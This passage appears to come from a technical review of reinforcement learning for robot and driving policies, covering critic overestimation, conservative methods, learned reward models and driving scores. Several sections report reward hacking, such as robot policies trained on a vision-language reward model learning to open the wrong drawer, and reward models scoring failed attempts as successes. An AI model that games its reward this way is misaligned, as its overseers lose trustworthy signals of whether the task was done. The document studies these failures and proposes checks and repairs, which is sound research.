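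If the logs instead contained 1,000 passes at 40 km/h and still no child, the estimate of 13 would be based on real recordings. A method that lowers estimates for unfamiliar actions would not lower this one, because the logs include the action and lack only a possible consequence of it.

### What the critic's scores showed on real robots

Shi and colleagues examined their critic on the AirPods assembly and egg cooking tasks described earlier. At 80 situations from the demonstrations, they generated 50 action chunks from the policy before reinforcement learning and 50 from the policy after it, using the same starting noise for both. The final critic for each task then scored both sets.

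| | AirPods | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's score for the policy's actions, before training | 32.79 | 53.84 |
| Same, after training | 37.66 | 59.66 |
| Critic's score for the demonstrators' actions | 33.58 | 54.24 |
| Correlation between the critic's slope and observed progress | 0.36 | 0.28 |

On AirPods, the critic's score for the policy's actions rose from slightly below the demonstrators' score to about four points above it. The policy may have found better movements, or it may have found movements that the critic overrates, because training pushed it towards high scores from that critic. Shi and colleagues therefore say the scores cannot distinguish a real gain from exploitation of the critic's errors. The actions moved only slightly further from nearby demonstrations, but this doesn't rule out exploitation, they point out, because a critic can be wrong even close to the data. They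 rely on the robots' success rates as the independent evidence of improvement.

The correlations come from a fairer test because it used an imitation policy that had never trained against the critic. Shi and colleagues took 50 of that policy's attempts and checked whether actions that leaned in the direction of the critic's slope were followed by more progress. On average they were, but with a correlation of 0.36, the slope still pointed the wrong way in many individual cases. The test covers only situations that the imitation policy reached. It also relied on a learned reward model to measure progress, so it could miss an error shared by the critic and the reward model.

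New attempts can reveal that an action is overvalued, for instance when an eggshell breaks, provided the reward model detects the failure. Shi and colleagues disturbed the robot during the AirPods task to test whether it could recover. When someone reshuffled the tray as the robot reached into it, the policy recovered in 70% of trials after offline training and 88% after online training. This supports practising on the robot, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a more accurate critic.

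### Learning values only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Shi and colleagues use, keeps unrecorded actions out of the critic's targets. It replaces $\bar Q(s',a')$ with a state value $V(s')$, which a second network learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\right|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[u<0]$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The loss gives a weighted average called an expectile, which is the ordinary average at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.9$ the loss penalises a value that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded actions without a search for a maximum.

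If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 10 and half are worth 0, $\tau = 0.9$ gives $V = 9$. If only one in a hundred is worth 10, it gives $V = 0.83$. A single high value therefore has little influence, whether the recording was lucky or overrated or the action was truly excellent. In the second case, raising $\tau$ to 0.99 increases $V$ to 5 but makes the estimate more vulnerable to overrated recordings.

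Lin and colleagues attribute IQL's weaker results on long tasks to this caution, but their results only partly support that explanation. When they paired each critic with the same imitation policy and ranking procedure, plain Q-learning beat IQL in two of six simulated environments, by 41% to 34% and 87% to 84%. IQL did better in the other four, in one case by 79% to 61%.

IQL protects the critic's targets but not necessarily the policy, which in FlowDPG can still follow the critic's slope beyond the recordings.

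### Deliberately low estimates

Many methods train two critics, known as twin critics, and use the lower estimate. Others train a larger ensemble. If the critics' errors are independent, the effect in the example with ten worthless actions is as follows.

| Estimate used | Average bias per backup | Limit at a discount of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | +1.54 | +152 |
| Lower of two | +0.67 | +67 |
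| Lowest of five | −0.19 | −19 |

Two critics reduce the bias by more than half, and five turn it into an underestimate. Adding critics requires more computation, and enough of them make the policy avoid good actions. These results also assume that the critics' errors are independent, but critics that learn from the same recordings may extrapolate alike. If all five extend the rising line between force and value beyond 25 newtons, even the lowest estimate is too high. Park and colleagues tried value ensembles in their scaling experiments and found no substantial improvement across the board.

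Disagreement between critics has other uses. In *QF3* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a variant of OGPO updates the policy on an action only if all critics agree on whether the action is better or worse than average. *FlowCritic* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains one critic to generate a range of possible returns, and gives less weight in training to situations where the range is wide relative to its average. This reduces noise, but a street where a child occasionally runs out also has a wide range of returns, so the rule could give less weight to the situations that matter most for safety.

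A conservative penalty acts on the critic directly. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's loss that, in simplified form, is

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\right).$$

The training loss can include a term that, when minimised, lowers the value estimates for actions the policy proposes and raises those for recorded actions. An unrecorded action then gets the highest estimate only if the other training targets strongly support it.

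Lin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the cube task. The policy stayed closest to the data at $\alpha = 2$, but success peaked at $\alpha = 10$. Success fell at higher values, and they attribute this to the penalty lowering all the critic's estimates until they barely differed between good and bad actions. A developer who tuned $\alpha$ for success alone would therefore have chosen 10, where the policy strayed further from recorded behaviour than it did at 2.

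### Using observed results and shorter tasks

Monte Carlo training avoids bootstrapping by setting the target for each step to the total reward that followed it in the recording, so the critic's errors cannot feed back into its targets. Singh and colleagues note that observed returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next. They also note that these returns reflect how well the recorded behaviour did, which limits how far the policy can improve on it.

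The variation matters most for rare hazards. In the van example at 40 km/h, the average collision penalty is 5 points per pass. An estimate of this penalty from 1,000 recorded passes has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance can easily hide or exaggerate the hazard.

Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026) point out in *Generative Value Classifier* that Monte Carlo values also can't combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording has a good grip on the drawer handle, then a clumsy pull that fails, and another has a poor grip, then a good pull. The Monte Carlo estimate gives the good grip the value of a failure. A bootstrapped critic can instead learn that a good grip leads to a state from which a good pull succeeds.

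*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, to compare training with and without bootstrapping for a model that estimates the chance of success during an attempt. The bootstrapped version tracked task progress substantially better. Its estimate stayed low early on and rose sharply once the robot had grasped and placed the object. So avoiding bootstrapping doesn't automatically give a more useful signal.

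Singh and colleagues still use bootstrapping, but they keep each backup within a single subtask so that value estimates propagate over fewer steps. Their critic first generates a text description of the current subtask, such as grasping an object, and then estimates only how well an action will advance that subtask. This critic improved policies on four real-world tasks with two-armed robots, including hanging up a shirt.

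The critic can then miss consequences that appear later. For example, the grasping subtask still ends in success when the portafilter is badly gripped. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. Shorter horizons help limit errors that build up over many backups, but they are poorly suited to delayed harm.

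### Keeping the critic's corrections near tried actions

FlowDPG fixes the size of each correction and uses an extra loss to keep its one-jump estimate accurate. Without the extra loss, the error in the estimate settled about ten times higher, so training used the critic's slope at points further from the data. Without the fixed size, the training loss swung up and down instead of falling steadily. Removing both safeguards gave a success rate of 72%, only slightly lower than removing the fixed size alone. Shi and colleagues infer that both safeguards address the same problem, a misdirected signal from the critic.

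QF3 sets a firmer limit. It trains a flow policy while the robot, usually in simulation, keeps making new attempts. For each stored action $a$, it blends in noise $x_0$ and estimates the finished action in one jump, much as FlowDPG does. Before the critic scores that estimate, software limits how far it can lie from $a$:

$$\hat a = a + (1-t)\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(v_\theta - (a - x_0),\; -c,\; c\right).$$

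The clip cuts off anything beyond $\pm c$, separately for each number in the action. Suppose the robot has tried pulling a drawer at 20 newtons, $c$ corresponds to 5 newtons, and $t = 0.6$. The critic then scores only pulls between 18 and 22 newtons. If the network's output lies beyond the limit, the critic's slope has no effect on that part of the action, and only the imitation loss can bring it back.

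The limit restricts each update but not the total change. Once the robot has tried 22 newtons, that attempt joins the stored data, and the limit then allows 24. But the robot tests each increase before the next one, so the results can reveal a harmful force if the reward measures the harm.

Kim and colleagues found the clip essential. On a simulated humanoid, training without it collapsed even at a tenth of the learning rate. The clip also stayed active after the early stages. At the three points they checked on the same humanoid, 81% to 83% of the numbers in each action were within the limit and received the critic's slope. The rest were outside the limit and did not receive it.

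QF3 also improved an existing robot policy in simulation. When the policy threw bottles into a bin, its success rate rose from 91% to 95%, and successful attempts were 22% faster. When it loaded a dish rack, the share of plates that fell back out dropped from 21% to 8%. Without the clip, performance on both tasks dropped sharply before it recovered. In simulation such a drop only wastes time, but on a real robot it would mean a period of badly controlled movements.

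QF3 has its own drawbacks. On a separate set of simulated manipulation tasks, Kim and colleagues first trained the critic alone for 20,000 to 100,000 steps, because following the slope of an untrained critic is risky. For fine-tuning, they also needed an extra loss to keep the policy close to the original.

### The cost of staying close to the data

Every method that keeps a policy near its recorded data also limits how much the policy can improve. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) measured this trade-off on nine simulated walking and running tasks. They used TD3+BC, a simple method that balances the critic's score against distance from the recorded actions. The average task score was 66.6 with a strong pull towards the data, 41.9 with a moderate pull and 19.3 with a weak one.

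They then trained four policies in sequence, keeping the first close to the data and each later one close to the policy before it. The averages rose to 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. The best of these is well above anything in the first set, so a strong pull towards the data had kept the policy from improving as much as it could. When the pull was weak, even the sequence often failed.

Only the first policy in the chain supplies actions for the critic's targets. Choi and colleagues found that this policy's actions stayed closer to the recordings than those of ordinary TD3+BC, while the final policy's actions moved further away. This suggests that the critic can usefully learn from actions close to the recordings while the robot uses actions further from them. However, the researchers did not establish that the critic became more accurate, and the actions furthest from the recordings still have the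 least evidence to support them.

Caution can also rule out actions that safety requires. If no recorded driver braked at full force, a penalty on unrecorded actions lowers the value estimate for full braking as well as for squeezing past. A critic that only ranks samples from an imitation policy, as Lin and colleagues recommend, also can't choose an emergency stop that the policy never generates.

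### Whether the critic or its use is the weaker link

Developers can try to improve a policy by working on the critic or on how the policy uses it. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared the two in 15,488 training runs. How the policy used the critic often mattered more. The main exception was a long maze with a reward only at the end, where the choice of critic mattered more. With the same type of critic on a simulated walker, weighted regression scored 99 and gradient training scored 191. Gradient training did better than weighted regression, or about as well, in 15 of 16 settings.

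The 2025 scaling study by Park and colleagues focused on long tasks of that kind, with more flexible policies and far more data. Accumulated error in the critic became a central obstacle in that study. The two results are compatible because longer tasks put more backups between an action and its reward, which makes the critic's errors matter more.

In 2026, Lin and colleagues again found that how a policy uses the critic has a large effect on success. They kept IQL's method of learning values but used the critic only to rank samples from an imitation policy, not to train the policy. Average success across 30 simulated tasks rose from 48% to 68%. The choice of critic also mattered a lot. On the cube task, the same imitation policy succeeded 79% of the time with one critic and 26% with another.

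Swerdlow and colleagues also provide evidence that the critic matters. Their critic estimates how likely an action is under each possible return, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the action's expected return. They report gains over leading conventional critics, including when the policy and ranking procedure are the same. The calculation compares returns for one action at a time, so an action that is unlikely under every return can still get a high score, and ranking alone would not flag it as unfamiliar.

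Better critics and better ways of using them may still leave a policy unprepared for new situations. In the 2024 study, Park and colleagues let policies continue training on new attempts in six simulated tasks. In many of the tasks, the policies improved in situations they reached by their own actions but barely improved in situations from the original data, where they already did about as well as they could. Collecting more varied recordings helped, even when the recorded actions were worse.

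## How reward labels mislead robots

Even a perfectly accurate critic does not help if the rewards it learns from are wrong, as with the yanked drawer.

### Where robot rewards come from

The most trusted reward labels come from a person who judges each attempt, as in the espresso and laundry experiments. This is slow, because a single training run can take thousands of attempts. Engineers sometimes write a rule instead, but such rules break easily. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tracks coloured pixels in part of a camera image to decide whether an object is in place. In simulation, software can compute an exact reward from the exact position of every object, but those positions aren't recorded in a real kitchen.

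Many developers therefore use a learned reward model, such as a success classifier or a progress estimator. A success classifier takes a video of an attempt and outputs either a yes-or-no label or a probability of success. A progress estimator predicts how much of the task is done, often at every moment of the attempt. Both are now often vision-language models, which also take the written instruction and so can score tasks that were not in their training data.

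In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models to score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The main obstacle was that public robot recordings show almost only successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. When the smaller model was trained without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

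The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from three sources, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B came first on a benchmark of 22 models, all but two of them from 2025 or earlier, with an average error of 0.67 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. In simulation, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Average accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but it can hide the most important kind of error.

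### False positives and false negatives

Lee and colleagues show three robot attempts that Gemini scored wrongly. In the first, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave it 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer and got 2. In the third, the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel, and Gemini gave it 5. When the researchers asked for a description of the first video, Gemini described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling the box along, but the video doesn't clearly show either.

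A false positive rewards a failure, so training makes that failure more likely. A false negative withholds reward from a success, so the policy has less reason to repeat it. The damage depends on whether the errors are random or follow particular behaviour. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of failures and misses a fraction $m$ of successes, whatever the robot did. A policy that truly succeeds with probability $p$ then earns an average reward of

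$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + (1-m-f)\,p.$$

As long as $m+f$ is below 1, a policy that truly succeeds more often still earns more reward, so random errors slow learning but don't change which policy is best. But if the classifier passes every attempt in which the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, a policy that always blocks the view earns a perfect reward without ever opening the drawer.

Results from Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that real false positives are of this second kind. They used a vision-language model as a success classifier for a simulated robot that had to move a can to a target. On short clips cut from demonstrations, the classifier labeled 26.1% of the unfinished attempts as successes and missed none of the finished ones. They then had a second model repeatedly rewrite the classifier's instruction, keeping each change that reduced errors and weighting false positives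 far more heavily than missed successes. With the final wording, the classifier labeled no unfinished attempts as successes but missed 31.2% of the finished ones.

If the errors had been random, the factor $1-m-f$ would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.69 and learning should have slowed slightly. Instead the policy learned much better, probably because the original classifier often labeled attempts successful as soon as the robot picked up the can, which rewards a robot for never putting it down. On a second task, fitting a nut onto a peg, the reward from the original wording climbed throughout training while true success stayed at zero. The rewriting also helped a real arm learn to put a lid on a pot, and worked about as well there as a hand-defined success test.

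However, all the clips came from correct demonstrations, so every "failure" among them was a correct attempt that had not finished yet. A perfect score on these clips doesn't show how the method would label a robot that finishes the wrong task. The rewritten instructions can also mislead people. One described a blue stick as red because that wording fitted the classifier's errors better, and a safety reviewer who read it would get a poor idea of what earns the reward.

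### Rewards that robots exploit and rewards too weak to learn from

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) classifies failed training runs by comparing the reward model's progress estimates with the true results. It calls a failure reward hacking when estimated progress is high but true success is low. When both are low, it calls the failure signal-limited, because the reward never gave the policy enough to learn from.

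The reward model SOLE-R1 writes brief reasoning about the video at each step, then a progress number that becomes the reward. SOLE-R1's developers tested it on 40 tasks, mostly simulated, with robots that began with random movements and had no demonstrations. The robots succeeded in at least half of their attempts on 24 of the tasks. They reached that success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. Runs with the two general models failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures were mostly signal-limited.

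A manual review of 100 attempts is consistent with this. Imagined success was the main error in 9% of SOLE-R1's failures, compared with 35% to 42% for the three general models in the review. Missing a brief event, such as first contact or the release of a latch, accounted for 34% of SOLE-R1's failures, compared with 14% to 19% for the general models. These are shares of each model's own failures, so they don't measure how often each model fails.

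A signal-limited failure is usually safer than reward hacking. The robot hovers near the object or repeatedly taps the handle, and the low score shows the developer that training has not worked. After reward hacking, the developer sees a high score even though the robot has not done the task. Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues left recordings of genuine failures out of the training data and kept only successes, some with parts played backwards. They also state that SOLE-R1 cannot replace robot safety mechanisms, since policies can still exploit its errors.

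How developers turn progress into reward matters as well. SOLE-R1's reward at each step is the current progress estimate, so a robot that hovers where the task looks half done collects that half-done reward at every step. The reward in FlowDPG, the method of Shi and colleagues for assembling AirPods, depends on the change in progress instead:

$$r_t = \phi(o_{t+H}) - \phi(o_t) + b\,\mathbb{1}\left[z(o_{t+H}) > z(o_t)\right] + r_t^{\text{end}}.$$

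Here $\phi$ is a learned estimate of progress between 0 and 1, $o_t$ is the camera observation, and $H$ is the length of an action chunk. The second term adds a fixed bonus $b$ when the estimated stage $z$ advances, for example from opening the case to grasping an earbud. The last term adds a reward when the whole attempt succeeds. A robot that hovers gets no reward from the first term, because progress doesn't change.

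Shi and colleagues removed parts of this reward to measure what each contributed.

| Reward | Attempts that completed every stage |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 92% |
| No progress term | 80% |
| No stage bonus | 76% |
| Final success only | 60% |
| Imitation, with no reward | 64% |

With final success as the only reward, the robot often skipped the earbuds and put the case directly in its final place. The labels were all correct, but the robot holds a closed case twice, once before opening it and once after filling it, and the two moments look almost the same on camera. With no reward in between, the critic could not tell them apart, so it gave a high value to putting the case down even before the earbuds were inside.

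If each version had 25 attempts, as in the main comparison of methods, 60% and 64% differ by one successful attempt. The fall from 92% is much clearer and supports using detailed rewards for long tasks, but each added term is another estimate that a policy can exploit. The stage bonus has no matching deduction for going backwards, so a robot could in principle collect it repeatedly by undoing and repeating a stage.

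### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Reward hacking is easy to notice when true success stays at zero. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues reported a case that is much harder to spot because true success rises at the same time.

A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres, with the upper drawer already partly open. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. A diffusion policy trained on demonstrations opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and 14.1% ended in a wrong-object failure.

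They then trained this policy further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes movements more likely when an attempt goes better than a value network predicted. Each run used 5,040 new attempts. The reward came from Robometer, a published vision-language reward model that takes eight frames of the attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and outputs the probability of success at the last frame. Control runs started from the same policy and used the same training method, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had really opened, which the simulator measures exactly.

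| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The first two rows are averages of five runs each, and the other rows are averages of three. The researchers tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs. The gap between Robometer and the control was 9.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.8, and three further runs with each reward gave a similar result. Since only the reward differed, it caused the increase.

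The published recipe also uses Robometer's progress estimates and ends an attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of failures involving the wrong object passed that threshold, compared with 73% of true successes.

Luo and colleagues next tested the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials for the original policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but the Robometer policy still failed on the wrong drawer more often than it opened the right one. Its rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher than that of the policy trained on true completion, with a 95% interval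 from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size.

Using the wrong drawer put nobody at risk in this experiment, but a robot that fetches medicine could make the same kind of mistake with two similar bottles.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the policy succeeds more often after training. Both checks passed here.

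The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the original policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall, but only 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure hides the weak one because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, such as never moving a drawer far enough. Robometer separated the others from successes well, with an AUROC of .914:

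$$\tfrac{72}{424}\times .539 + \tfrac{352}{424}\times .914 = .850.$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76, so a developer can't find this fault by requiring a slightly higher overall score.

Robometer's scores depended on whether a drawer opened, and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup" and rescored the same videos, nearly all the scores dropped close to zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than attempts that opened the top one.

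Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on videos of the right action applied to the wrong object. RoboReward's training data already included artificial failures made by changing the instructions, yet the model gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. One possible reason is that the prompt used to create the artificial failures suggested a completely different object for the lowest score. Reward models may need examples where the wrong object is close to the right one, such as the next drawer up.

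### Predicting which failures will grow

The success check passed because training replaced ordinary failures with both successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues explain this with the regularised optimum derived earlier, in which training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by $e^{\beta r}$. If $p(c)$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, then for a small amount of training

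$$\left.\frac{d \ln p(c)}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = \mathbb{E}[r\,|\,c] - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the attempts it is compared with, even if it scores lower than success. On the drawer task, successes averaged .64, wrong-object failures .61 and all attempts together .32. The remaining failures therefore averaged only about .18, and they became less common while successes and wrong-object failures both became more common.

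The formula also roughly predicts the size of these changes. Luo and colleagues reweighted the original 512 attempts until their average reward had risen by as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Across all eight Robometer runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Other predictions were further off. For a classifier trained on simulator labels, the method predicted 33 points more success, but training produced only 16. Training can also create behaviour that the original policy never showed, which reweighting cannot predict.

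Stronger optimisation produces different results because the highest scores then count most. In another set of runs, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a choice among 24 fixed noise inputs, a simple form of the noise steering described earlier. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same procedure with the true completion reward reached 54 successes. The falling success rate would have alerted the developer to the problem in the Robometer run, but the milder training gave no such warning.

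A second task tested the rule before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. The rule therefore predicted trouble only when a similar-looking decoy was in that position.

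| Target's position and decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| First, with a near-red decoy | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second, with a near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First, with near-red and blue decoys in turn | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success completely removed the wrong-object stacks, so the increase in these stacks again came from Robometer. The third arrangement contains the same near-red scenes as the first but adds the blue decoy. This helped because Robometer scored blue stacks very low and the policy chose one position for both colours.

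The zeros are weak evidence that the policy can recognise the red cube, because within each arrangement the target was always in the same position in both training and testing. A policy that had learned only to take the first cube would score just as well, but it would fail if someone swapped the cubes.

### A check before training and a way to repair the reward

Developers can use this rule to test a reward model before training. They run the original policy a few hundred times, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. In the experiments, the test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the attempts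 from video.

Luo and colleagues applied the test to nine sets of training runs, and it was correct for all nine. They made seven of the predictions before training. The test would also have worked on the physical arm, where the original policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its trials.

To use the test, the developer has to judge which attempts compete. In the second stacking arrangement, wrong-object stacks scored .52 and all attempts averaged .34, so a comparison with all attempts would have wrongly predicted an increase. The right comparison was with successful stacks, which scored .73. The developer also has to think of the failure beforehand and see it often enough to measure its average score. If the original policy never knocks over a glass, its attempts don't show how the reward model would score that. Both tasks were also simple and had an obvious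 wrong object.

When the test predicts trouble, training more gently only delays it, since wrong-object failures grew at every stage of training measured. The researchers changed the reward instead. After each simulated attempt, software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the video frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show the drawer in its original position, and the attempt gets a low reward. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27.

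Training with this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points. These results were almost the same as those from training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased wrong-object stacks, they fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, at about the same success rate. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the benefit came from the reset.

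The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can move objects back and software that can identify which objects the instruction names. Resetting the unnamed objects removes any penalty for disturbing them along with the reward, a safety drawback that the experiments did not measure. If a robot opens the right drawer but knocks a glass off the counter on the way, the reward model receives frames with the glass back in its place.

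A stricter rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, ruled out too much. Of the original policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training under the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A penalty for side effects would need a limit that allows a nudged drawer but not a broken glass, and someone would have to set that limit for each object.

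## How driving scores mislead planners trained to maximise them

Developers of driving policies often don't need the learned reward models used for robot arms. Driving recordings include a map and the positions of surrounding vehicles, so software can calculate the reward from a written formula. Anyone can read the formula and see what it leaves out, but a planner trained on it can still score better while driving worse in ways the formula doesn't measure.

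### How the score is built

In driving research, the policy is usually called a planner, and its action is a plan for the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. A common score for plans is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *NAVSIM* to replace measuring how far a plan lies from the recorded driver's path. The distance measure penalises a safe plan for differing from the driver's choice, and planners that ignored the cameras could do well on it.

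In NAVSIM, the planner receives sensor data, the car's speed and a command such as "left", and outputs a four-second plan. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along the plan, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Software then calculates

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
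|---|---|---|
| $NC$ | No at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; 0.5 after hitting a static object; otherwise 1 |
| $DAC$ | Drivable-area compliance | 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface, otherwise 0 |
| $EP$ | Progress of the "ego" car, the one the planner drives | Distance along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover, from 0 to 1 |
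| $TTC$ | Time to collision | 0 if the car, holding its speed and direction, would at any moment be too close to a collision; otherwise 1 |
| $C$ | Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

Because $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply everything else, a plan that hits a cyclist scores 0 however much progress it makes. A plan that passes every check with progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. If the car makes the same progress in the oncoming lane and meets nobody there, the score is still 0.917. NAVSIM's software calculates a measure of driving direction but gives it zero weight in the formula.

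Dauner and colleagues tested 151 planners and found that PDMS agreed more closely with results from closed-loop simulation than the distance-based measure did. In closed-loop simulation, the planner replans as the car moves. They caution that a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, because the test leaves out other drivers' reactions and errors that build up over time. The formula also omits traffic lights and stop signs.

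### How much risk the formula accepts

Earlier driving rewards had cruder faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and could test nine reward functions in detail. Seven of the nine gave a higher reward for crashing halfway through a trip than for leaving the car parked. The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before each function gave a higher reward for staying parked. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times that of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

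PDMS passes the parked-car test because it gives 0 to a plan that hits a person and 7/12 (about 0.583) to a plan that stands still. The stationary plan gets those points for time to collision and comfort, even with no credit for progress.

PDMS does less well at discouraging risk. Suppose a slow pass of the parked van makes half the possible progress and scores 0.792, while a fast pass makes full progress and scores 1. Even if the slow pass never hits anyone, the fast pass has the higher average score unless it hits someone more than about 21% of the time. Trained planners collide far less often than that, because most scenes offer a safe way to make progress. But PDMS barely rewards slowing down for a rare hazard. A 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a child lowers the fast pass's average score by 0.0005, about as much as losing five centimetres of progress on a 40-metre plan.

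### Training a diffusion planner on the score

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, attached a diffusion planner to a vision-language model and trained it first by imitation. They then trained it on PDMS. For each scene, the planner generates a group of plans and NAVSIM's simulator gives each one a score $r_i$. Software compares each score with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

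Training makes the denoising steps that led to plans with above-average scores more likely, and those that led to below-average scores less likely. An extra loss keeps the planner close to its imitation-trained version. The method needs no critic because the whole plan is one action and receives its full reward at once. So if a bad plan gets a high advantage, the error is in the score.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in score count as much as a large one. In a group of two plans, if one scores 0.917 and the other crashes and scores 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. Two safe plans that score 0.921 and 0.917 also get +1 and −1. Once the planner stops crashing in a scene, training can push as hard for a 1% gain in progress as it did against the crash.

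This training raised PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 4.9% to 2.2%, and the progress score rose from 81.1 to 83.5. The collision score hardly changed.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, used a different method, DIPOLE, which trains two versions of the planner. One gives more weight to high-scoring plans and the other to low-scoring ones. To produce a plan, software combines their noise predictions as

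$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon^{+} - \omega\,\epsilon^{-},$$

where a larger $\omega$ moves the plan further from what the low-scoring version would do. Ordinary advantage-weighted regression has no such push away from bad behaviour.

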